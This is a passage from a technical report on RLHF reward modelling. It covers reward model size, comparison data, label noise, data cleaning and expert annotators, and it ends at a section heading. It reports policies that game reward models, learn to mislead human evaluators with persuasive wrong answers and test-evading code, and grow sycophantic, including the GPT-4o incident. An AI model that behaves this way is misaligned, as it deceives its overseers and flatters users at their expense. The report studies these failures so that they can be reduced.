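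This is good evidence that a larger reward model reduces a real form of overoptimization. The reward models learned from the same kind of labels, so the smaller model's extra preference for length cannot be target error. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller model lacked the capacity to judge content or needed more comparisons to learn to do so. The result also still needs confirmation from people, since the ArenaHard judge is a language model.

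The reward models' scores on the public benchmark RewardBench were a poor predictor of these differences, ranging from 92.0% for the smallest model to 95.2% for the largest. Models with more parameters also didn't always score higher. A reward model based on the newer Qwen3-14B, with the language model's reasoning mode turned off, scored 91.7%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's training focused on mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences. Developers should therefore compare several pretrained models before choosing a larger one.

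Changes to training that take less compute can replace part of what a larger reward model provides. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model and a KL penalty, RLHF was stable for only 350 steps. Averaging the loss within each response before averaging across responses extended this to 550 steps, and squashing the rewards into a range from −1 to 1 as well extended it to 950. The ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and then to 50.8, while the style-controlled score rose from 43.1 to 46.6 and then fell to 45.8, so the last 400 steps may have improved mainly style. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable and did slightly better without these measures. That test used a different and much stronger policy, so comparing the two sets of scores can't isolate the effect of the extra parameters.

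### Correct answers and matters of taste

How much a larger reward model helps depends on what it has to judge. *WorldPM* trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, with users' votes as labels. In tests with planted errors or well-written but irrelevant answers, loss fell as a power law in the amount of training data at every model size. Tests with a known correct answer required a larger model, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them with more data.

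The 72-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over the 7-billion-parameter one on subjective preferences. The labels for these tests came from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, from trained annotators, and from GPT-4. More training data did not help either, and sometimes it increased the loss.

Style explains part of this. As the models grew, they relied less on length and formatting, but many of the Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 still favoured long, heavily formatted answers, which lowers a larger model's score. After an adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one except on the GPT-4 labels. When each model chose the best of 256 responses, the larger one chose shorter responses and scored clearly higher on ArenaHard. On Alpaca Eval, which also uses a language model as judge, it showed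 an advantage only after the adjustment.

Whether the larger model was better on subjective questions therefore depends on the intended reward. Discarding a preference for length is a loss if the developers want to predict users' votes, but a gain if they consider that preference a bias. The flat results also partly reflect differences between the StackExchange users who supplied the training labels and the raters who supplied the test labels. A developer who uses labels from the same raters for training and testing could see more benefit from a larger model.

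### Reward models that reason before scoring

A developer can also use more computation for each judgement without enlarging the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, did this with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter reward model. For each prompt, the model writes principles for judging the responses, then critiques of them, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each. Reinforcement learning trains it to give the highest score to the response that the label marks as best.

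The generated text varies from run to run, so the model can judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. Mistakes that differ between runs then tend to cancel, much as label noise does over many labels, but a mistake that appears in every run remains. A second model, trained to predict whether a critique leads to the labelled answer, can discard the lower-rated half of the critiques before the scores are added.

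On RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM with 32 runs per judgement performed about as well as a 671-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way and run once. The results are more mixed when it is compared with an ordinary reward model, which outputs only a number. The figures below are accuracies in percent for two 27-billion-parameter models that start from the same language model and have compatible training data.

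| Reward model | RewardBench | Human votes | Checkable answers | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, score only | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs with weak critiques removed | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |

Reasoning helped most on RMB, a benchmark labeled mainly by GPT-4. On the human votes from Chatbot Arena, even 32 filtered runs did not quite match the ordinary model. The evidence for reasoning reward models is thus weakest for subjective human preferences, where developers have no answer key.

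Liu, Wang and colleagues also left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work. They measured its accuracy on fixed responses, which does not establish how accurate it would remain against a policy optimized to exploit it. Its compute requirements also differ from those of a larger model. Training a policy can require millions of scores, and each would require generating up to 32 sets of principles and critiques.

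### Whether a larger model also learns the raters' mistakes

The main objection to training a larger reward model is that it imitates raters more closely, including their consistent mistakes. If raters reward flattery, a model that imitates them better will reward it too. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them.

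*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters favour responses that accept the user's premise, the reward model can learn that agreement is good in general. Optimization then increases sycophancy whenever sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the initial policy's high-scoring ones. The paper also cites work going back to Perez and colleagues in 2022 for the claim that sycophancy tends to grow with model size.

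The evidence for that claim mostly concerns language models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested Google's PaLM models on questions from Perez and colleagues. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate at which answers matched the user's view by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of following instructions, also raised the rate. The experiment varied the size of the models that gave the answers, so it does not isolate the effect of reward model size. The results do suggest that larger pretrained models are better at picking up what a user believes, which could help or harm a reward model built on one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of scale as dependent on the setting and lists model family, preference data and evaluation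 design as possible confounds.

A reward model may not need to be large to learn a bias that is easy to detect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described each comparison by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and used a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices. The regression reached 71.3% accuracy on held-out comparisons, against about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, the labels favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs. Keeping a reward model small would probably not stop it from learning this preference.

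A larger reward model may reduce sycophancy if raters favor agreement only when the user is correct. Suppose users state a correct opinion in 80% of prompts and a mistaken one in 20%. Raters choose the more agreeable response 65% of the time when the opinion is correct and 35% of the time when it is mistaken. Overall, they choose it in 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of comparisons, so a reward model that cannot distinguish the two cases learns to reward agreement in both. A larger model that can distinguish them learns to reward agreement with correct opinions and correction of mistaken ones, so the small model's sycophancy is capacity error. But if raters choose the agreeable response 65% of the time in both cases, sycophancy is target error, and the larger model will reproduce it.

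Real datasets contain both patterns. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three human preference datasets validated the user. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker choices, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate.

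For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Training a larger reward model on the Chatbot Arena votes would clearly favor misplaced agreement, while training it on Community Alignment would slightly discourage it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples, which is accurate enough to support a difference as large as 23.4 points. A developer can run the same kind of check on existing labels before paying for a larger model.

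A larger reward model may also generalize past scattered labeling mistakes because it has better representations. Suppose raters miss a fifth of the bugs in a set of programs, and the bugs they miss have nothing in common. The rule "working code is better" fits most of the labels, while each mistake is an exception that the reward model would have to memorize separately. With one label per program pair, these mistakes look just like label noise during training. A model that already has a good representation of whether code works can learn the rule from fewer examples and ignore the exceptions. This doesn't help if the missed bugs are all in well-commented programs, because the model can then also learn that "comments are better."

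The *WorldPM* results give this reply some support. StackExchange votes are an imperfect guide to correctness, yet the largest model trained on them improved on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests with known answers, so it evidently learned something more general than the voters' habits. But nobody measured how often the voters were wrong, so the experiment cannot show that the model overcame their mistakes.

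*WorldPM* compared how strongly the models and the voters favoured longer answers. All the models favoured them more strongly than the voters' labels did. This excess shrank as the models grew, with no sign that larger models came to favour length less than the labels did. The remaining excess is hard to interpret because noise in the labels weakens their correlation with length. If random mistakes reverse a quarter of the labels, the correlation is half what it would be without noise, so a perfect model of the voters would appear to favour length twice as strongly as their labels do.

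None of these studies tested reward models of several sizes trained on labels with a known, consistent mistake. A developer could easily do so with questions that have an answer key. In one copy of the data, the developer would reverse the label whenever the wrong answer agrees with the user. In a second copy, the developer would reverse the same number of labels at random. If larger models recover the correct answers from the second copy but not from the first, better representations help only with random mistakes, and correcting consistent ones requires different labels.

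## What more comparisons of the same kind reduce

Buying more comparisons is the simplest way to spend money on a reward model, because the raters, their instructions and the source of the responses all stay the same. The label target therefore stays the same too, so more comparisons reduce estimation error but not capacity error or target error. Coverage improves only if the new responses come from a later policy.

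### How random mistakes average out

Suppose that citing a source makes a response slightly more likely to be the better one, so that the response with the citation is better in a share ½ + δ of pairs. Raters pick the wrong response in a random share ε of pairs. Their labels then favour the citation in a share ½ + (1 − 2ε)δ of pairs, so the noise shrinks the pattern by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The chance variation in that share over N pairs stays at about 1/(2√N). To see the pattern as clearly as with perfect labels, the reward model therefore needs

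1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many if raters are wrong 10% of the time, 4 times at 25% and 100 times at 45%. With too few comparisons, a reward model may also memorize wrong labels, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* warns that policy optimization then amplifies the errors.

When 50% of the labels are wrong, they carry no information, and above that rate more labels only strengthen the wrong conclusion. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels for two simulated robot-hand datasets with the task's true reward and found that they contradicted it in 55% and 60% of cases. The raters may have found the movements hard to judge, or they may have valued something that the task's reward leaves out. In either case, more labels from them would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

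When raters make a consistent mistake, more comparisons of the same kind make the reward model more likely to learn it. Suppose raters choose a persuasive wrong answer over a plain correct one 60% of the time. The correct answer still wins a majority by chance about 13% of the time in 20 comparisons, but only about 0.2% of the time in 200. With unlimited data, the reward model scores the wrong answer log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher, and nothing in the data indicates that this is a mistake.

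### The data sweep with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of adding comparisons that contained no labeling mistakes, because their gold model's labels were correct by definition. For best-of-n, they tried every combination of reward model size and amount of data. For reinforcement learning, they varied the amount of data for only one reward model size, 12 million parameters. More data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization under both methods.

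With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on guessing. Larger models did not pass this threshold substantially earlier than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of their other internal findings, so it may be an artifact of the setup. A developer shouldn't assume the same threshold applies to current models.

Extra passes over the same comparisons helped much less than new comparisons. A model that guesses has a held-out loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as the four passes, gave 0.655. The improvement over guessing was about 0.009 with repeated data and 0.038 with new data. Gao and colleagues chose this range of dataset sizes because performance rises sharply within it, so quadrupling a dataset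 that is already large should bring a smaller improvement.

The coefficients α and β of the overoptimization curves follow a less clean trend with data than with reward model size, so the sweep did not yield a formula for planning what to buy. If reward models with equal held-out loss were equally robust, a developer could use that loss instead and spend on whichever of size and data lowers it more cheaply. To test this, Gao and colleagues plotted each reward model's held-out loss against the gold score of the response it picked from 1,000 samples, but they consider the evidence weak.

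### A scaling law for the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for data by treating reward optimization as a selection problem. In their model there is a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable candidate with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between responses and can move the policy at most a KL distance K from the initial policy, which chooses without knowing the rewards. Under these assumptions, the expected gain in true reward over the initial policy satisfies

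gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof establishes two separate limits, the first of which comes from the KL distance. A standard inequality between probability distributions implies that, for any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K). Intuitively, a KL distance of K lets a policy pick the best of roughly e^K responses, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

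The number of comparisons sets the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward of only μ. On average, at most 2pM of the responses in the data suit a given prompt. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best of them, which gives the limit σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This argument holds however the developer trains the reward model, even if the labels are noisy.

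Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. They compare about √(2M) responses with one another, each pair once, and rank them by their share of wins. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, some rankings are wrong, but the loss from these mistakes shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

The logarithm inside a square root makes large datasets expensive to improve. If p is 1 and K is not the binding limit, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound from

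σ√(2 log 60,001) ≈ 4.69σ

to

σ√(2 log 600,001) ≈ 5.16σ

which is an increase of 10% for ten times as many labels. The return is better when comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another. With p = 0.001, the same purchase raises the bound from 2.87σ to 3.58σ, or 25%. If K is the smaller of the two terms, the extra comparisons do not raise the bound at all. To benefit from more data, the developer has to allow more optimization, with K growing in step with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL distance, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many responses.

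The theory predicts that expected true reward levels off under harder optimization but never falls, because it assumes a reward model that scores each response at its expected true reward given the data. A trained reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses, so Aouad and colleagues needed an experiment to test whether the formula describes real reward models.

The researchers' gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They repeated the measurement with exponential tilting, which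 reweights the sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For each series of proxies, they fitted a + b·f(M) to the peak gain, using four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each fit explains, for four of the series under exponential tilting. Best-of-n gave similar values.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
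|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between √log M and log M, since log M fits nearly as well in several rows and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. A statistical test favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, but showed no clear difference for the smallest one. The choice hardly matters for a budget, because each tenfold increase in data adds the same gain under log M, and under √log M the step from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds only 11% less than the step from 3,000 to 30,000.

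In the noisy condition, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The trend held, but R² fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% the abstract reports. They suspect that when labels are noisy, more comparisons are needed before the trend becomes clear.

The experiment supports the shape of the curve more than the bound's exact values. The KL distance at n = 8,192 is about 8, so with p = 1, K would become the binding limit once M passed about 1,500. Yet the measured gains kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p is far below 1 in practice, or real reward models stay so far under the bound that it does not constrain them. The formula does seem to hold when rewards are not normally distributed, since the gold scores were skewed for the four prompts that the researchers inspected.

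The researchers also kept 300 comparisons per prompt while increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the results don't show how much additional comparisons on the same prompts would help. They trained no policy. The labels again came from a gold model rather than people, so there was no target error. With human raters, the same curve would at best show progress toward the label target.

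### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer with money for 12,000 labels can label 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times. Suppose each rater is right 75% of the time and raters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

The majority labels are more accurate, but there are only a third as many. By the noise formula above, 12,000 labels with 25% mistakes are worth about 12,000 × 0.5² = 3,000 perfectly labelled pairs. The 4,000 majority labels, with 16% mistakes, are worth about 1,900. Training on all three labels for each pair, so that a two-to-one split counts for less than a unanimous vote, raises this only to about 2,000. When labels are the only cost, it is therefore better to spend the money on labelling new pairs, which also add new prompts and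 responses.

The advantage disappears if each pair is expensive to prepare, for example because developers have to pay specialists to write prompts or run a long agent task to produce each response. Under the same assumptions, three labels per pair are a better use of money once preparing a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a label.

Most experiments comparing repeated labels with labels for new examples come from outside preference learning. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) compared the two on a fixed budget for object detection, where annotators draw boxes around items in an image. Repeating labels lowered accuracy very little, but the extra labels were worth buying only with training methods designed for several annotators. A developer can also make this choice separately for each example. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) estimates whether another label for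 an example would be more informative than labelling a new one. On image and tabular data, this method produced more accurate classifiers with far fewer labels than many other selection methods.

The 84% figure depends on raters making independent mistakes. If their 75% accuracy comes from a quarter of pairs that mislead everyone, a majority of any size is still right only 75% of the time. Most rater pools probably fall between these extremes. In the earlier example, each rater makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs, and all raters share a bias toward the wrong response on 20% of pairs. One rater is then right 74% of the time, a majority of three 78%, and a majority of any size at most 80%. Using three labels instead of one removes much of the random error but leaves the shared bias in place.

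### Cleaning the comparisons already collected

A developer can also try to find and remove wrong labels instead of collecting more labels to outvote them. This is worthwhile only if the noise does real damage, and moderate noise may not. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some of them at random. With 25% replaced, the models matched the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on clean data, and with 50% replaced they still learned something useful. But a random level favors the right response almost half the time, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of all labels. RewardBench accuracy is also weak evidence of how well a reward model would hold up under optimization.

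Finding the wrong labels requires another judge. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a 2025 study of open preference datasets, checked their labels against an independent reward model and found that the two disagreed on a non-negligible share in most task categories. It recommends filtering by reward, but a disagreement does not show whether the label or the reward model is wrong.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and scored the responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods.

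| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs whose label a majority of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse those labels instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove pairs whose label GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

Removing disputed pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is clearly better, so reversing the label corrects nothing. Some of the disputed labels were right to begin with. Using several judges worked better than using one, partly because a single judge has to pick a winner even when both responses are harmful,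 so it keeps about half of such pairs.

Yeh and Li say that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best, but their results vary too much to make this a general rule. One method trains eight reward models on the dataset and removes the pairs in which the preferred response scores only slightly higher than the rejected one, or lower. On UltraFeedback, this lowered the average score at every removal rate from 10% to 40%.

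A larger problem is that the final judge was also a reward model. If it and the six models that did the cleaning all favor long answers, removing pairs labeled in favor of the shorter answer raises the measured score whether or not the policy improves. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o as a judge and reported that it agreed well with people on a sample of 50 comparisons. They had no ground truth for the labels, so they could not count how many good comparisons each method discarded. This kind of cleaning moves the label target from the raters' preferences toward those of the filtering models. It reduces target error only where the models' preferences are closer than the raters' to the intended reward.

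Very large-scale data collection can also include cleaning. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after curation. Human annotators checked a small part under strict rules, and language models labelled more pairs using the human labels as examples. In each round, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. Reward models then filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

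Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit both the amount of data and the curation. Their annotators had to check facts with a search engine and test code by having it run, so the project did more than collect additional labels of the same kind. The two reward models also started from different language models. The result is still a reason to examine the data before moving to a larger reward model.

A developer who has a small set of trusted labels can use them to decide how much each noisy comparison should count. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, start by giving every comparison a weight of 1 and train a reward model. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the trained model's loss on the trusted set, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat. They can also make the weight a function of a comparison's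 content, which lets them weight new data without repeating the search.

Driss and colleagues tested this weighting on 155,577 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. Their trusted set contained 6,796 mathematics, science and coding comparisons from qualified annotators or automatic checks. On a held-out set of the same size and kind as the trusted set, weighting reduced the loss to 0.578, 15% lower than with ordinary training. The best method that only discarded data reached 0.619. The 15% figure implies a loss of about 0.68 for ordinary training, barely below the 0.69 of random guessing. The more than 150,000 ordinary comparisons were therefore of little use for these technical questions until the researchers used better labels to decide which ones to trust.

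The comparison with ordinary training somewhat favors weighting, because the ordinary reward model was not trained on the trusted set. Part of the gain also comes from emphasizing technical questions rather than from removing noise. The weights cannot be negative, so the method can remove a wrong label's influence but cannot count that label as evidence for the other response. If almost all the raters make the same mistake on some kind of question, weighting cannot correct it because there are few correct labels to emphasize, and the developer has to buy new ones from people who do not make that mistake.

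## What expert annotators reduce

Expert annotators can help in two ways. They may make fewer random slips than ordinary raters, which reduces estimation error, and they may avoid consistent mistakes about things a layperson cannot check, which reduces target error. Buying more ordinary labels can replace the first benefit but not the second. Suppose ordinary raters make random mistakes on 16% of pairs and experts on 5%. By the noise formula, one expert label is then worth

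(1 − 2 × 0.05)² / (1 − 2 × 0.16)² ≈ 1.75

ordinary labels. If an expert costs five times as much, ordinary labels are the cheaper way to reduce noise, unless the pairs themselves are expensive to prepare. The case for experts therefore depends mostly on whether ordinary raters share mistakes and whether optimization exploits them.

### Mistakes that ordinary raters share

Confident wording is one source of shared mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions that made the text more cautious or more assertive. Crowdworkers marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

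| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. Cautious responses contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained the most. Each crowd figure already uses the majority judgement of several people on each response, so voting did not remove the mistake.

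The researchers are not ideal experts, since they knew what they were testing. They also checked only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between their figures for cautious and assertive text could be partly chance. The 22-point gap between them and the crowdworkers on assertive text is too large to be explained by chance.

A separate group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of responses. Refusing a reasonable request lowered their ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, although good responses may simply sound more assured. A reward model trained on such ratings is more likely to learn to reward tone than accuracy.

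*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used a regression to analyze Anthropic's crowdworker labels and found a modest preference for agreement. No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses. Optimizing responses against the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

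They then gave the same preference model a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling produced more truthful responses with this prompt than without it. The model's parameters did not change, so it could already recognize the more truthful responses but did not normally score them highest. A larger model trained on the same labels would not necessarily have done better.

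### What happens when a policy learns to convince its raters

These studies show that raters have biases, but they don't measure how much harm optimization does by exploiting them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having people judge a policy's responses before and after training. In one task, the policy answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for difficult algorithmic problems. Both tasks had an answer key, so the researchers could check whether the evaluators' judgments were correct.

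The evaluators had relevant experience. For the questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they hired 10 university students with experience in Python, who could run the code and write their own tests. Evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for this task and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0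 otherwise. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong responses accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
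| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct responses barely changed. The last column covers only problems the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from more convincing wrong responses. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, although this counts unsure evaluators as rejecting the response.

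After training, the policy supported its wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The initial policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and failed the evaluator's first test.

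Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the results. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question settings and for 90% of those who judged programs, so the increase was not limited to a few gullible people.

The programming result is an especially clear case of target error. The reward was a fixed rule modelled on how evaluators worked, so the error could not have come from a reward model's size or training data. The question-answering results are less clear because a learned reward model can add its own errors. But human approval would not have risen if the policy had exploited only those errors.

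Wen and colleagues also trained policies with the answer key as the reward, the experiment's closest equivalent to perfect expert labels. These policies were more often correct and misled evaluators far less than those trained on the ordinary rewards, so much of the damage came from the labels. On the question-answering task, however, this reward did not improve the arguments, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. If experts mark only whether an answer is right, the policy gets no reward for explaining it well.

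### How much sycophancy comes from preference labels

More recent work suggests that better comparisons would remove only part of a finished model's sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* attributed the behavior partly to human preferences, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that pretraining and fine-tuning on example responses had established most of it before preference training began. Preference training had little or no effect on most of the three benchmarks. In all the model families tested, the four most sycophantic datasets were collections of example responses rather than comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study of four preference datasets in which preferred responses were only slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones.

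A developer whose initial policy is already sycophantic should therefore consider paying experts to review the example responses too. The labels can still do harm even if their average effect is small. In open models, preference training may have stopped before the model learned to exploit a weak preference for agreement. A developer who optimizes harder, or gives users' approval more weight, can get a larger effect.

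### The GPT-4o update

This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when an updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT began flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

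Too little feedback is unlikely to have caused GPT‑4o's sycophancy, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But a thumbs-up records whether a user liked a response, while OpenAI's written guidelines explicitly discourage sycophancy. More ratings would have measured users' approval more precisely, but what users approved of would have matched the guidelines no better.

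The weights on the two signals can determine which response wins. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response one point above a flattering one, and the user ratings score the flattering response two points higher. The honest response wins if the ratings have less than half the weight of the primary signal, and the flattering response wins if they have more.

Automated evaluations didn't detect the problem, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. The testers were more concerned about tone and style, though, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Expert judgement is more useful when someone asks the experts about the specific fault.

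The incident is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company has not isolated the effect of the user ratings.

### Experts and ordinary raters on the same pairs

The effect of expertise can be seen most directly when experts and crowdworkers label the same responses. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analyzed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties as a separate label.

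Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. This looks like a substantial difference in label targets, but random mistakes could produce much of it. Suppose all four raters share the same target and each is right 84% of the time. Among pairs on which both groups are unanimous, the groups would still name opposite winners

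2 × 0.84² × 0.16² / (0.84² + 0.16²)² ≈ 7%

of the time. If raters are instead always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest, the figure is about 11%. The observed 9.2% lies between these two values, so it does not establish that experts and crowdworkers wanted different things.

Two groups of qualified raters can disagree just as much. MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chat models, has labels from its creators and from recruited experts. In 8.5% of the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners. A developer who relabels pairs with experts should therefore collect more than two labels per pair from each group.

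In both datasets, replacing one group's labels with the other's left the ranking of six language models unchanged. Jha suspects that reward models would still inherit the differences between the groups' labels, because a reward model learns from individual labels, while such rankings average over many pairs. But neither Jha nor Hosking and colleagues trained a reward model, so neither study measures how expert labels affect overoptimization. To find out, researchers could train one reward model on each group's labels for the same pairs, optimize a policy against each, and have well-informed judges with plenty of time compare the results.

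### Reward models trained on specialists' labels

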